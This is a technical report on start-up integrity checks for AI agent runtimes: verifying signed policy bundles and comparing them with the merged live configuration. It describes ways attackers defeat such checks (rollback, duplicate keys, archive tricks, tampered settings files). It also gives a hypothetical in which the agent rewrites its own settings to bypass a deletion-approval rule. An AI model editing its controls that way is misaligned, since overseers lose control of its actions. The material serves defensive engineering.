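# Start-up integrity checks for AI agent runtimes: comparing signed policy with the live configuration

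## What a start-up integrity check compares

An AI agent is a language model joined to software, called the agent runtime, that lets it take actions such as reading files, running commands, sending network requests and spending money. The model produces text, and the runtime treats some of it as requests to use tools, which it carries out or refuses. Before the agent takes its first action, a start-up integrity check compares the settings that are about to govern it with a policy that someone with authority has approved and signed.

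The runtime's settings specify the model and its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. They list the tools the agent may call, the files it may read and the network addresses it may reach. They can also cap its spending and name the actions that need a person's approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, keeps most of these settings in a few files. OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, a guide for administrators of the coding agent Codex, covers approval rules, confinement of the agent's commands, web search and outside tool servers. OpenAI runs Codex in-house under a network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

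The runtime enforces some settings, while others are only text for the model to read. Even if a system prompt forbids deletions, the model may still request one. When Microsoft announced its Agent Control Specification, a format for agent policies, it called such instructions useful but not enforceable, because they reach the model in the same stream as user input and possibly an attacker's text. Anthropic explains that Claude Code itself enforces permission rules, while prompt instructions shape only what the model tries to do.

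The enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks an action, such as a tool gateway, a network proxy or the operating system's kernel. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies an old three-part test from operating-system security to this component. Nothing should be able to bypass the enforcement point, nothing it governs should be able to alter it, and it should be simple enough to verify. A rule that exists only in a prompt meets none of these requirements.

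### Four versions of one policy

This report's running example is an invented agent that files supplier invoices for a small firm. Its policy has three rules: the agent may contact two hosts, `invoices.example.com` and `ledger.example.com`; it may spend at most 50 dollars; and a person must approve every deletion. Even a policy this short exists in four versions, which can differ.

The signed version is the one the firm approved. Hashes and a digital signature protect it. A hash is a short, fixed-length value that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. A digital signature is made with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key's holder signed exactly that data. A policy bundle packages the rules with a manifest of their hashes, and the publisher signs the manifest. Microsoft's *ADR 0029* (2026),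 a proposed design for the company's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit, uses this arrangement.

The installed version is the set of files on the machine. These files may have changed since they were signed, and the runtime may not detect the change. When Microsoft wrote its proposal in May 2026, the toolkit loaded any policy file that parsed as valid YAML (a common format for settings), without checking its hash or publisher.

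The loaded version is what the runtime holds in memory after combining every source. Claude Code, for instance, merges settings from an organization, a command line, two project files and a user file in a fixed order of precedence, and some environment variables override individual keys. Its status command lists the files that loaded but, according to Anthropic, doesn't show which file supplied each value. In a non-interactive run, Claude Code skips a broken user or project file and continues with the rest, so a file can be present and have no effect.

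The enforced version is what happens when the agent acts. Codex can hold a list of permitted domains, which a proxy applies to outgoing traffic. If network access is on and the proxy is off, the agent has unrestricted direct access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Similarly, OpenAI acknowledged in its June 2026 guide that on Windows, an administrator's ban on reading certain files applies to Codex's direct file tools but not to the commands Codex runs through a shell.

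Suppose an administrator edits the invoice agent's installed file so that deletions need no approval, a forgotten environment variable raises the spending cap to 500 dollars, and the network proxy fails to start.

| Version | Hosts | Spending cap | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Two | 50 dollars | A person approves |
| Installed | Two | 50 dollars | No approval |
| Loaded | Two | 500 dollars | No approval |
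| Enforced | Any | 500 dollars | No approval |

The signature on the original bundle is still valid. Hashing the installed files reveals the changed deletion rule but not the higher cap or the failed proxy. To find the higher cap, the check must examine the live configuration, which is the combination of files, defaults, overrides and remote settings that governs the agent. Even that comparison misses the failed proxy, which has to be tested directly, perhaps by trying to reach a forbidden host.

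### What existing designs compare

The simplest published design uses a single hash. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a policy engine hashes the agent's running definition at the start of a task and compares the result with the hash from the agent's registration. Any difference counts as a violation. The check takes little compute and can run before the agent takes a step, but a mismatch doesn't show which setting changed or whether the change matters.

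Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, compare three items separately: the model, one designated tool and a hash of the system prompt. In a simulated federation of organizations, the comparison raised the share of attacks stopped from 0 to 100 percent for a swapped model, from 81 to 100 percent for a tampered tool and from 27 to 100 percent for a rewritten system prompt. The 100 percent results are expected, because an equality test catches unequal values. The 0 percent baseline is more informative, because it means that nothing else in the simulation stopped a swapped model.

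The choice of items matters, though. Nguyen and Husain identify the tool by its module and function name, so the check would seem to miss code that changes while the name stays the same. All three of the invoice agent's rules could also change without affecting the model, the tool or the prompt. Nguyen and Husain's system checks permissions separately, at each tool call.

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification lets the policy's author choose which items to check. It defines eight points at which a policy can intervene. At the earliest, `agent_startup`, the policy can evaluate the configuration and environment before the agent runs. The policy can allow the start, warn, deny or escalate, and the host program must carry out the verdict.

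Equality is also the wrong test for settings that a local user may tighten. A "floor bundle" here means a policy bundle of minimum restrictions that local settings may tighten but not loosen. If the invoice agent's policy is a floor bundle, a local cap of 20 dollars passes and a cap of 80 dollars fails. Removing one of the two allowed hosts passes, and adding a third fails.

The products' own terms do not correspond exactly to this one. OpenAI separates "requirements", which users cannot override, from "managed defaults", which they can change during a session. Anthropic's "managed settings" generally replace local values, but for a few security-sensitive keys a stricter local value remains in effect. Microsoft comes closest to a floor with its proposed rule that no bundle may remove or weaken another bundle's prohibition.

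### The faults it should catch

The most ordinary fault is accidental drift, such as when someone edits a settings file on a production machine to fix an urgent problem and never restores it. Microsoft gives this case as a reason to repeat verification on a schedule, and OpenAI advises administrators to compare local settings with managed policy periodically. An agent's set of tools can also drift as operators add to it.

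A tampered file may produce the same mismatch, which a hash comparison can detect regardless of the motive. In May 2026, malware that spread through software packages added a start-up command to Claude Code's settings, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). A check that hashed only a separate set of policy files would miss this kind of change.

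A substituted bundle can have a valid signature and files that all match its manifest. For example, Microsoft considers an attacker who steals a publisher's key and reissues an existing version number with different contents. To detect this, the check needs an independent record of which bundle to expect.

An old bundle is harder to spot because it was once correct. If the firm used to allow the invoice agent 500 dollars, the bundle from that period still has a genuine signature. Replacing the current bundle with an older one is called rollback. Microsoft proposes a minimum version number for each publisher as a defence.

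The last fault is specific to agents. Configuration files load at the start of every session, and Li and colleagues point out that the agent can write to them. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes agents that keep their configuration in plain files with no integrity check, so an add-on can disable a security control once and the agent will reload the weakened file at each start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that after an agent has changed its own prompt or tools, the approved identity and scope no longer describe the running agent.

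An agent can change its own settings without an attacker being involved. Suppose the invoice agent runs into the approval rule on Monday and rewrites its settings file to finish the job. A start-up check would catch the edit on Tuesday morning, but it might not prevent the agent from using the new settings on Monday, because some runtimes apply changes while the agent works. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a permission rule that a user changes during a task takes effect from the agent's next tool call.

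A correctly configured agent can still follow a malicious instruction hidden in an invoice. Nguyen and Husain treat this as a separate problem, and a start-up check does little to prevent it.

### Refusing and recording

Engineers working on the first stages of computer start-up faced a similar problem long before agents existed and developed two responses. In verified boot, each component checks the next one before running it and refuses unapproved code. In measured boot, each component computes a hash of the next, called a measurement, stores it in a protected place and continues the start-up. Slim Bootloader's *Boot Guard* explains that measured boot does not halt on error because verification comes after the system has started. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* states that the measuring process does not verify the next component.

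Another party, called the verifier, must therefore judge the measurements. *What measured boot and trusted boot means for Linux* describes how the stored values are compared with ones calculated in advance from known good versions. For this, the verifier needs an attestation, which is a signed report of the measurements. *Use Measured Boot*, from the documentation for the attestation tool Keylime, describes a separate verifier that replays the machine's boot log and compares it with a reference state.

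If the invoice agent's runtime follows the verified-boot pattern, it finds the 500-dollar cap and does not launch the agent. If it follows the measured-boot pattern, it records the settings and launches the agent, which may spend the money before a verifier rejects those settings, unless the ledger withholds access until the verifier has approved them. However, the record gives the firm evidence that it can show to others. A system can do both. Omega, the design in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), continues booting only if verification succeeds, and it also measures the model and the agent's policy for a report.

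Protecting the machine's boot process does not automatically protect the agent's settings. Fuchsia's *Verified Execution* notes that in most systems with verified boot, verification stops at some privilege level and unverified code runs after that. A computer could therefore pass every check on its firmware and operating system and still start the invoice agent with the wrong cap.

A check that can refuse to start the runtime also needs a rule for cases it cannot decide, such as a missing file or an unreachable server. Failing closed means refusing to start in those cases too. Microsoft requires this in its proposal. A bundle that cannot be fetched or verified does not load, and the runtime never applies part of a policy. OpenAI's Codex did the opposite with the requirements it fetches from the cloud, at least as of June 2026. If the fetch failed and the machine had no valid saved copy, Codex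 continued without them.

### Who performs the check

Any such check must accept some keys and settings without further proof, and these are its trust root. *Roots of Trust are difficult* (mjg59, 2023) defines a root of trust more generally, as whatever must be trustworthy before anything else on the computer can be. In Microsoft's proposal, the trust root is a file, `trust.yaml`, which names the publishers and keys that a deployment accepts. It starts empty, so no bundle loads until an operator adds an entry. The file is unsigned. Microsoft relies on the surrounding platform to protect it, has the loader log its hash at every start, and lists a signed version as future work.

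The program that makes the comparison raises the same difficulty. mjg59 observes that checking a computer's firmware by its own report is useless, because malicious firmware can report that it is trustworthy, just as sound firmware does. An altered agent runtime can likewise report that its policy matches. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge this in their simulation, where the comparison happens within a single process. They left the result unsigned because a signature would add nothing when no separate, untrusted party produces the measurement. Microsoft's `agent_startup` policy also depends on the host runtime, which supplies the configuration snapshot that the policy evaluates.

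How much this matters depends on who has to trust the result. A firm that mainly worries about careless edits to its own agent can probably let the runtime check itself, since a careless edit to a settings file does not forge the result. The company that operates the ledger is in a weaker position, because it receives requests from an agent on someone else's machine, along with an assurance that the 50-dollar cap is in force. Before relying on that assurance, it needs to know who performed the check and have a reason to believe them.

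## Verifying the signed policy bundle

Before a runtime compares its configuration with the approved policy, it must verify that the policy it holds is the approved one. The bundle may have crossed a network and been stored in a registry since the firm signed it. In *ADR 0029*, Microsoft proposes a 17-step procedure that starts with the bundle's address and ends with the policy loaded.

Microsoft's proposal, ADR 0029, is dated 29 May 2026. In early June, Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the index of the toolkit's design decisions, listed it as under review, along with two older proposals that it builds on. One covers looking up publishers' keys, and the other, Microsoft's *ADR 0008* (2026), defines the canonical hashing and transparency log that ADR 0029 uses. ADR 0029 nevertheless describes these parts of the toolkit as already accepted.

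Code that Microsoft released a few days later seems not to include the procedure. The package, *agt-policies*, is an alpha release of the toolkit's next policy layer, dated 2 June on PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages. Its description covers finding, merging and loading policy files but mentions no signature check. The underlying engine can take parent files from web addresses, and the manifest format in Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* lists no field for a signature. The steps below are therefore a design, and some leave questions for the implementer.

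### Hashing the files and signing the manifest

Suppose the firm puts the invoice agent's three rules into three YAML files and packs them into a tar archive. With most of each hash and a few fields left out, the manifest might look like this:

```json
{
  "schema_version": 1,
  "publisher": "did:web:policies.example.com",
  "name": "invoice-agent",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "files": {
    "LICENSE": "5d0c...",
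    "policies/approvals.yaml": "77be...",
    "policies/network.yaml": "1c90...",
    "policies/spending.yaml": "e2a4..."
  },
  "created_at": "2026-09-01T09:00:00Z"
}
```

Each entry under `files` pairs a path with the SHA-256 hash of that file's raw bytes. The publisher then computes two values from the manifest:

```
content hash = SHA-256(JCS(manifest))
signature    = Ed25519-sign(private key, JCS(manifest))
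```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and Ed25519 is a standard signature scheme. The content hash identifies the whole bundle. The manifest contains every file's hash, so a single signature covers all the files.

JSON allows fields in any order and any amount of white space between them, so two programs can write the same manifest as different bytes and get different hashes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS) prevents this by sorting the fields, removing the white space and fixing one way to write each number and string. A signing tool in Python and a loader in Rust then produce the same bytes from the same manifest.

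The scheme assumes that no field name occurs twice. Suppose an attacker adds a second `version` field to an old manifest. If the parser that feeds the signature check keeps the original value while another part of the loader reads the added one, the signature passes and the loader uses a false version number. Microsoft requires the loader to reject duplicate names in the YAML files but doesn't mention duplicates in the manifest. Implementations should reject those too.

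The policy files get no canonical form. The loader hashes their bytes as they are, before a YAML parser reads them. To see why, imagine a checker that parsed the spending rule first and hashed the result, and an attacker who appended a second line to it:

```yaml
max_spend: 50
max_spend: 500
```

When a YAML file repeats a key, some parsers keep the first value, some keep the last and some reject the file. Suppose someone adds a second spending limit, of 500 dollars, below the original one in a signed policy. If the checker hashes the parsed policy and its parser keeps the first value, the hash won't change. If the runtime's parser keeps the last value, the agent could then spend 500 dollars under a policy that had passed verification. Hashing the file's raw bytes detects the added line regardless of how either parser handles it.

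Attackers can also target the parser. Some YAML parsers can create program objects from tags in a file, and attackers have used this to run code. A loader that parsed before verifying would expose such a parser to text from an unknown source. Even for signed files, Microsoft requires the loader to use a safe parsing mode and limit the number of rules and the length of search patterns, since a trusted publisher's bundle could still overload the policy engine. A small drawback of hashing raw bytes is that a tool that converts line endings will make the hash check fail, even though every rule stays the same.

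### Changing a rule or adding a file

If an attacker changes the cap in `spending.yaml` from 50 to 500 dollars, the loader, which hashes each file as it reads the archive, finds that the file's hash doesn't match the manifest and refuses the bundle. The attacker can get past that comparison by writing the new hash into the manifest. The loader hasn't checked the signature yet, so a match shows only that the files are consistent with the manifest in the same archive. The signature check a few steps later fails because the publisher signed a different manifest.

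An attacker could also leave the three rules unchanged and add `policies/zz-extra.yaml`, which allows every host. The listed hashes would still match, but a runtime that loads every file in the folder would apply the new one. Microsoft therefore has the loader reject any archive entry that the manifest does not list, as well as any listed file that is missing. As written, this rule would also reject `manifest.json`, which cannot contain its own hash, so an implementation needs an exception for it.

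Unpacking an archive can do damage before the loader has finished verifying the bundle. An entry with a path such as `../../trust.yaml` could overwrite the list of trusted keys. A symbolic link could send a later write elsewhere on the disk, and two entries with the same path could let a harmless file pass the check before a harmful one replaces it. Microsoft's loader must reject all of these before it writes anything. By default, it also limits an archive to 10 MiB and 256 files, and each file to 2 MiB.

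The proposal recommends keeping the verified files in memory and never unpacking them to disk. This prevents another program from replacing a file between the check and its use. Similarly, Microsoft says the alpha release writes its processed rules outside the agent's workspace so that nothing with access to the workspace can overwrite them before the engine evaluates them.

### Changing the publisher

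An attacker who can't forge the firm's signature can still sign an altered bundle with a different key. If the manifest names a publisher that `trust.yaml` doesn't list, the loader rejects the bundle immediately. If it names the firm, the loader uses the identifier `did:web:policies.example.com` to find a document on the firm's web domain that lists the firm's keys.

That lookup alone would make the policy only as secure as the website. An attacker who took over the domain could add a key to the document and sign with it. Microsoft prevents this by having operators pin each publisher's keys in `trust.yaml`. The file records a hash of the key itself, because an attacker can give a new key an old label. The loader accepts a signature only from a pinned key. When a publisher changes keys, the operator keeps the old one pinned until the bundles it signed have passed the age limit.

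An attacker could also exploit names by publishing a bundle called `invoice-agent` in a public registry and hoping that a careless installer picks it up. Microsoft's design always identifies a bundle by its publisher and name together, and the loader never searches several registries for a name alone.

A harder case involves a publisher that the firm does trust, but for something else. Suppose the firm uses a community group's bundle to filter offensive text, and a new version also changes the spending cap. The signature is genuine and the key is pinned. Each manifest has a section where the author declares what the bundle affects, but a careless or dishonest author could leave the cap out. The loader therefore ignores that declaration and works out the answer from the rules themselves. For the invoice agent's own bundle it would derive the following:

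| Rule | Derived capability |
|---|---|
| Contact only two hosts | `touches_egress` |
| Spend at most 50 dollars | `touches_cost_controls` |
| A person approves deletions | `requires_human_approval` |

The operator lists the capabilities each publisher is allowed, and the loader refuses any bundle that exceeds them. The community group's new version fails because it changes cost controls, which the group has no permission to do. The loader also refuses a bundle with a section it doesn't recognise, since an author could hide a rule there, unless the operator has chosen to accept unknown sections from that publisher.

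These capabilities record which areas a bundle touches, but not the direction of the change. A cap of 50 dollars and a cap of 500 dollars both count as `touches_cost_controls`. If the firm's own publisher issued a bundle with the approval rule removed, the loader would derive one fewer capability and would not reject it. The mechanism helps confine outside publishers to their subject, but it doesn't protect the firm from a bad bundle issued by a publisher with broad permissions.

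### Pinning one exact bundle

Several bundles can pass every check so far, including each past version the firm has signed. The lockfile, `agt-policies.lock`, narrows these down to one. Because registries often let a publisher move a label such as `invoice-agent:1.4.0` from one package to another, the tool in Microsoft's design resolves the label to a fixed identifier at installation. It records this identifier in the lockfile with the bundle's content hash. At each start, the loader must find the same identifier and hash.

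The lockfile must also list every bundle that another bundle depends on. A manifest must identify each dependency by its exact content hash rather than by a range such as "version 1.2 or later", so a new release of a dependency can't be loaded unnoticed. The loader applies the same procedure to each dependency, by default to a depth of four.

Microsoft wants developers to run this procedure when they build the application, too. The result depends on the bundle, `trust.yaml`, the lockfile, the date, the key document at the publisher's domain and later revocations, so Microsoft's description of the procedure as a pure function of the first three isn't quite right. A bundle that passes on the day of the build can correctly fail at start-up a month later.

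By default, the loader also requires an entry in a transparency log, an append-only record of published bundles that outsiders can inspect. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then pairs and hashes the results until one hash covers the whole record, and the log's operator signs that last hash. To prove that a bundle is present, the log supplies the neighbouring hash at each level, and the loader recomputes the top hash. Proofs stay short because each further level doubles the number of entries covered. Microsoft's sample lockfile contains entry number 18,923,441, and a log of about that size needs at most 25 hashes per proof.

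The log makes it hard for a publisher, or anyone who steals its key, to secretly send one customer a special bundle. Microsoft also wants to prevent anyone from publishing the same version number, such as 1.4.0, twice with different contents, and allows either the log or the installer to enforce this. If only the installer enforces it, an attacker can submit the second bundle directly to the log.

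A publisher withdraws a bad bundle by adding a signed revocation to the log. The signature must come from a trusted, unrevoked key or from a recovery key that the operator pinned beforehand. A revocation is permanent, so a publisher who makes one by mistake has to issue a new version. Operators can act without the publisher by adding a bundle's hash or a key to a list in `trust.yaml`.

Publisher revocation works less well on an offline machine. The lockfile can store the log's proof, and Microsoft relies on this to avoid network requests during ordinary starts. However, the stored proof shows only that the log contained the bundle at installation, not that the bundle hasn't been revoked since. If the firm revokes version 1.4.0 on Wednesday, a machine still using Monday's proof will keep accepting that version until it checks the log again or someone edits the machine's own list.

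### Expired bundles

The manifests in ADR 0029 carry a creation date rather than an expiry date, and the operator sets a maximum age, which is 365 days by default. If the firm's bundle dates from September 2026 and nobody renews it, the loader will reject it in September 2027.

A publisher might try to keep a bundle valid for longer by giving it a creation date in the future. Microsoft prevents this by comparing that date with the log's timestamp, and the loader rejects the bundle if the log recorded it before its stated creation date. The age limit still relies on the machine's clock, so an attacker who can set the clock back can make an expired bundle valid again.

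A one-year limit is also long for a policy. It excludes forgotten bundles but does little to stop an attacker from restoring last month's bundle, which would still be within the limit.

### Rollback

Suppose version 1.2.0 of the invoice bundle, from June, sets a limit of 500 dollars, and version 1.4.0, from September, lowers it to 50. An attacker replaces the new bundle with the old one. The old bundle can still pass verification because its signing key is still pinned, the log contains it, and it is only a few months old. To detect the replacement, the loader needs a record from outside the bundle of which bundle it should currently expect.

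The lockfile is one such record. It contains the hash of version 1.4.0, so the substitution fails. But Microsoft's proposal does not include a signature on the lockfile, and an attacker who can replace a bundle on the machine may be able to replace the lockfile beside it. A loader that consults the log will refuse version 1.2.0 if the firm has revoked it there, but firms do not usually revoke every version they replace.

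The remaining check is the minimum version in `trust.yaml`. If the minimum is 1.3.0, the old bundle fails even with a matching lockfile. If the operator entered 1.2.0 when first adding the publisher and never changed it, the old bundle passes. The proposal describes no automatic way to raise the minimum, so this protection depends on someone remembering to edit the file after each important release.

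The minimum version also applies to all of a publisher's bundles, which causes a problem in Microsoft's own samples. The sample `trust.yaml` sets a minimum of 1.2.0 for a publisher called Contoso, but the sample lockfile contains a Contoso bundle for cost limits at version 0.4.1, which the procedure as written would reject. A publisher with several bundles would have to keep their version numbers in step, or the operator would have to set the minimum low enough for the lowest-numbered bundle, which weakens the check for the others. A separate minimum for each bundle would avoid the problem.

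A more basic weakness is that the minimum is stored in `trust.yaml`. An attacker who can write to that file can lower the minimum, or add a key and sign whatever they like. The loader logs a hash at each start, which leaves evidence of the edit but does not stop the runtime from starting. The evidence helps only if the attacker can't alter the log and somebody compares the hash with the one they expect.

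Signing `trust.yaml`, which Microsoft has left for later, would prevent the attacker from editing the minimum but would not by itself prevent rollback. The attacker could restore June's `trust.yaml` together with June's bundle. Both would have valid signatures, and June's minimum would permit June's bundle. The proposal also suggests that the build system sign a statement containing the hashes of `trust.yaml` and the lockfile, but the attacker could restore an old statement along with the files it matches. Any signed record of the minimum can be rolled back in this way, so the minimum must ultimately depend on something that the attacker cannot return to an earlier state.

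The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates securely, addresses the network part of this problem. Every metadata file includes a signed version number and expiry date. The client stores the last versions it accepted and refuses lower ones, so the minimum accepted version rises automatically. One small file, the timestamp, expires quickly, so the publisher has to keep signing new copies. If an attacker blocks the new copies and keeps serving old ones, the client detects this when the last timestamp expires. Another file, the snapshot, lists which versions belong together, so the attacker cannot combine June's spending rules with September's network rules.

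An age limit of 365 days serves the same purpose as that timestamp, but the firm could take up to a year to find out that its machine had stopped receiving current policy. With a timestamp that lasted a day, it would find out within a day. But a machine that was offline for a weekend would have no valid timestamp on Monday, and somebody would have to decide whether to start the agent. The client also keeps its record of past versions on its own disk. An attacker who controls that disk can restore an earlier copy of the record, and the old metadata will then work until it expires.

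A hardware monotonic counter resists this attacker better. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them, can hold a counter that software can raise but not lower. Deleting the counter and making a new one does not help, since the chip starts the new one no lower than the highest value it has recorded. The firm would put a whole number in each signed manifest, say 7 in June's and 8 in September's. The loader would refuse any bundle whose number was below the counter. Once September's bundle was in service, the loader would raise the counter to 8, where it would stay even if someone restored the entire disk.

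| Where the minimum is kept | Attacker serves an old bundle | Attacker also rewrites the disk |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned `trust.yaml` | The load fails if the operator has raised the minimum | The attacker lowers the minimum |
| Signed `trust.yaml` | The load fails if the operator has raised the minimum | The attacker restores an old signed copy |
| The Update Framework | The load fails once the client has seen newer metadata | Old metadata works until it expires |
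| Hardware counter | The load fails once the counter has risen | The load still fails if the loader reads the counter |

The condition in the last cell is serious because the chip only stores a number, and an attacker who replaces the loader can leave out the comparison. A virtual TPM is weaker still, because whoever runs the host may be able to restore the TPM's saved state along with the disk. Counters also block legitimate rollbacks. If version 1.4.0 blocks legitimate invoices, the firm can't go back to version 1.2.0 after the counter has risen, and must sign the old rules again under a new number. It makes sense to raise the counter only when an older bundle would be dangerous, not at every release.

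### Open Policy Agent and agentkernel

Microsoft's Agent Control Specification uses Open Policy Agent (OPA), a popular open-source policy engine, to evaluate one of its rule formats. OPA has its own signed bundles, in which a file named `.signatures.json` contains a signed token that lists each file with its hash. OPA checks the token against a key from its settings, confirms that the bundle contains exactly the files listed, and then compares the hashes. It would catch the changed spending cap, the extra file and the unknown key much as Microsoft's loader would.

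OPA treats its JSON and YAML data files differently, however. It parses them, sorts their fields and hashes the result, so that a change of layout doesn't break the signature. This is convenient for authors, but it makes the check depend on the parser, which Microsoft's design avoids. OPA also doesn't check a bundle's age or order. A bundle can carry a revision label, but OPA doesn't treat one revision as newer than another, so a bundle from June would still pass in September. Whatever delivers the bundles has to protect against rollback.

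agentkernel, a program that runs coding agents in isolated virtual machines, has a smaller verifier, and its source code (version 0.18.1) shows exactly what it checks. A bundle there is a single text of rules in the policy language Cedar, with a version number, an optional expiry date, a signature and the name of a key. There is no archive, so the attacks that depend on one disappear. The function `verify_bundle` finds the named key in a list of trusted ones, confirms that the key is within its dates and checks the Ed25519 signature.

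The last two checks are conditional. The function checks expiry only if the bundle has an expiry date, so a bundle signed without one never expires. It checks the version only if the calling code passes in a minimum. In the project's tests, a version 5 bundle passes against a minimum of 3 or 5 and fails against 6, while another test verifies a bundle without a minimum. The function doesn't record the last version it accepted, so the calling code has to store that number somewhere safe and supply it each time. This is the same problem as with `trust.yaml`, but in a different program.

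The code also illustrates why a canonical form has to be unambiguous. agentkernel signs three values joined end to end:

```
payload = version (8 bytes) + expiry date as text + policy text
```

The signed bytes don't mark where the date stops and the policy starts. An attacker could take an expired signed bundle, empty its expiry field and move the date to the front of the policy text. The joined bytes would be identical, so the signature would pass, and the function would skip the expiry test. The attack probably fails, because a Cedar policy can't begin with a bare date and the parser should reject it. But enforcing the expiry date would then depend on a parser that runs after verification. A marker or a length before each value would remove the ambiguity, and so would signing a JCS manifest.

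### What a valid signature proves

If the invoice bundle passes all of Microsoft's checks, the firm has good evidence of its origin (the holder of a pinned key signed it) and its integrity (nobody has changed it since). If the lockfile is current and the minimum version is sound, the firm can also be fairly confident that the bundle is the one it means to use now. The evidence of origin is unreliable if an attacker has stolen the signing key.

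A signature does not show that the rules are sensible. If an administrator types 500 instead of 50 and signs the result, every hash will match, the log will permanently record the mistake, and the loader will accept it on every machine. Microsoft offers an optional check on how a bundle was built, but it does not assess whether its rules are well chosen.

Verification ends when the loader hands the parsed policy to the runtime. A local setting there, such as the forgotten environment variable, can still override the policy, so a valid signature does not guarantee that the rules are in force.

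## Comparing the bundle with the live configuration

Microsoft's verification procedure doesn't examine environment variables, command-line options or local settings files, so even repeating it on a schedule wouldn't reveal that one of them had replaced the signed spending cap. After the loader returns the signed policy, a start-up check therefore also has to determine which settings will govern the agent and compare them with that policy.

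### How settings combine

Most runtimes begin with default values inside the program and let other sources replace them in a fixed order. ZeptoClaw, a small agent runtime, ranks environment variables above its settings file and the file above the defaults. If the invoice agent's runtime worked this way, its spending cap could come about as follows:

```
built-in default       max_spend = 100
settings file          max_spend = 50
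environment variable   max_spend = 200
live value             max_spend = 200
```

Defaults can also vary between builds and versions. Whoever builds ZeptoClaw can choose its default model, so two builds of the same code may start with different models if no file or variable sets one. If the invoice agent's file left out the spending cap, the default of 100 dollars would apply, and an upgrade that raised the default would raise the live cap without changing the file.

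Some runtimes let environment variables override almost any setting. In ZeroClaw, another agent runtime, the variable's name gives the path of the setting it overrides, in the same form that `config set` accepts, according to ZeroClaw's *Environment Variables*. A check that looked for a short list of known variables would miss most of these overrides. A command-line option may then replace the same value again for a single run. Remote settings, such as the requirements that Codex downloads, can change without anyone making a change on the machine.

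OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, also keeps some settings only in memory. *Cascading Configuration Resolution*, a third-party guide to its code, describes five layers of settings. The highest layer holds overrides that OpenClaw doesn't write to the settings file.

NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the machine. If the agent tries to reach a host that its policy doesn't list, a component called OpenShell blocks the request and asks the operator. NVIDIA's *NemoClaw Security Best Practices* explains that each approval is added to that sandbox's policy and survives restarts until someone destroys and recreates the sandbox. If an operator approved a third host for the invoice agent on Monday, the agent would start on Tuesday with three allowed hosts, although nobody had edited the original policy file.

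The model can also change outside the file. NVIDIA's *Switch Inference Models at Runtime* describes a version of NemoClaw in which the agent sends its model requests to a gateway. An operator can switch to another model from the same provider at the gateway alone, without changing the settings file inside the sandbox. Switching to a different provider also requires environment variables, which a script uses to patch the file when the sandbox starts.

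Even finding the right file can be difficult. NVIDIA's *Runtime Controls and Sandbox Mutability* names `/opt/nemoclaw/openclaw.json` as the file that OpenClaw reads, while its more recent *Understand Runtime Changes* names `/sandbox/.openclaw/openclaw.json`. A check written for one path could keep hashing a file that no longer affects the agent.

The merged result depends on the rules for lists and deletions as well as the order of the sources. In one NVIDIA benchmarking tool, nested groups of settings merge, a later list replaces an earlier one, and the value `null` deletes a setting. Under these rules, a local file that listed one new host would leave the invoice agent with only that host, whereas a runtime that joined lists would give it three. A local value of `max_spend: null` would delete the cap, and the agent could then spend whatever the runtime permits when no cap is set.

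### Pull request 940

At first, NemoClaw froze OpenClaw's settings file when it created the sandbox, so changing the agent's model meant recreating the sandbox. *feat: runtime config mutability* (ericksoa, 2026), NemoClaw pull request 940, proposed a way to avoid this.

It adds a separate overrides file and an environment variable that gives its location. Each time OpenClaw loads its settings, a new function reads the frozen file, merges the overrides onto it and returns the result. If the invoice agent's cap were in the frozen file, an override would work like this:

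```
frozen file      {"model": "A", "max_spend": 50}
overrides file   {"max_spend": 200}
in memory        {"model": "A", "max_spend": 200}
```

A hash of the frozen file would match before and after the change. The merge function does protect one group of settings by discarding any override under `gateway`, which includes the gateway's access token. But the list of settings that users may change is in the command-line tool, not in the merge function, so someone who could write directly to the overrides file could apparently change settings that aren't on the list.

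ericksoa's first attempt had no effect on the running gateway. OpenClaw's build process had copied the loading function into six files, and the patch changed one of them while the gateway used another. After patching all six, ericksoa put an invented model name in the overrides and found it in the gateway's log. A separate checking program that recalculated the merge could make a similar mistake. It might predict a cap of 50 dollars when the runtime was using 200, or the reverse.

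An automated reviewer, CodeRabbit, found another way for the two to differ. The overrides file has the extension `.json5`, a format that permits comments, but the merge function accepts only strict JSON. When it can't parse the file, it returns the frozen settings. If an administrator lowered the cap to 20 dollars and added a comment, the agent would keep its 50-dollar cap.

It is safest to check the merged settings in the process that will run the agent, and to have the runtime use that same copy. Otherwise, the runtime may use different settings from the ones that were checked.

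The pull request was still open on 26 March 2026, a day after ericksoa submitted it. NVIDIA later documented a `config set` command with a similar purpose, but that doesn't establish that the company merged the pull request. The command tests the complete new settings with OpenClaw, then replaces the file and updates its stored hash at the same time. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the command last wrote, but not that the firm approved its contents.

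### Equality and conformance

The simpler test requires the live configuration to be identical to the approved one:

```
hash(live) = hash(approved)
```

Here `live` is the complete set of merged settings in a canonical form, with every default filled in. Without the defaults, a file that omits the cap and a file that sets it to the default value would have different hashes even though they have the same effect. The hash must also exclude values that change at every start, such as a session number or a temporary access token. The list of exclusions should be short, because the test does not check excluded settings.

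A floor bundle calls for a different test, since it permits local settings that are stricter:

```
permitted(live) ∩ forbidden(floor) = ∅

and, for every ordered setting s,
live(s) is at least as strict as floor(s)
```

The first line means that the live configuration permits no action that the floor forbids. An action has to include the circumstances that matter to the rules. Deleting an invoice with a person's approval and deleting it without approval are separate actions, and the invoice agent's floor forbids only the second. The second condition covers settings with a scale, such as the spending cap.

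Suppose the signed floor and the installed file both set a cap of 50 dollars. The tests would then give these results:

| Change on the machine | File hash matches | Live settings equal | Live settings conform |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
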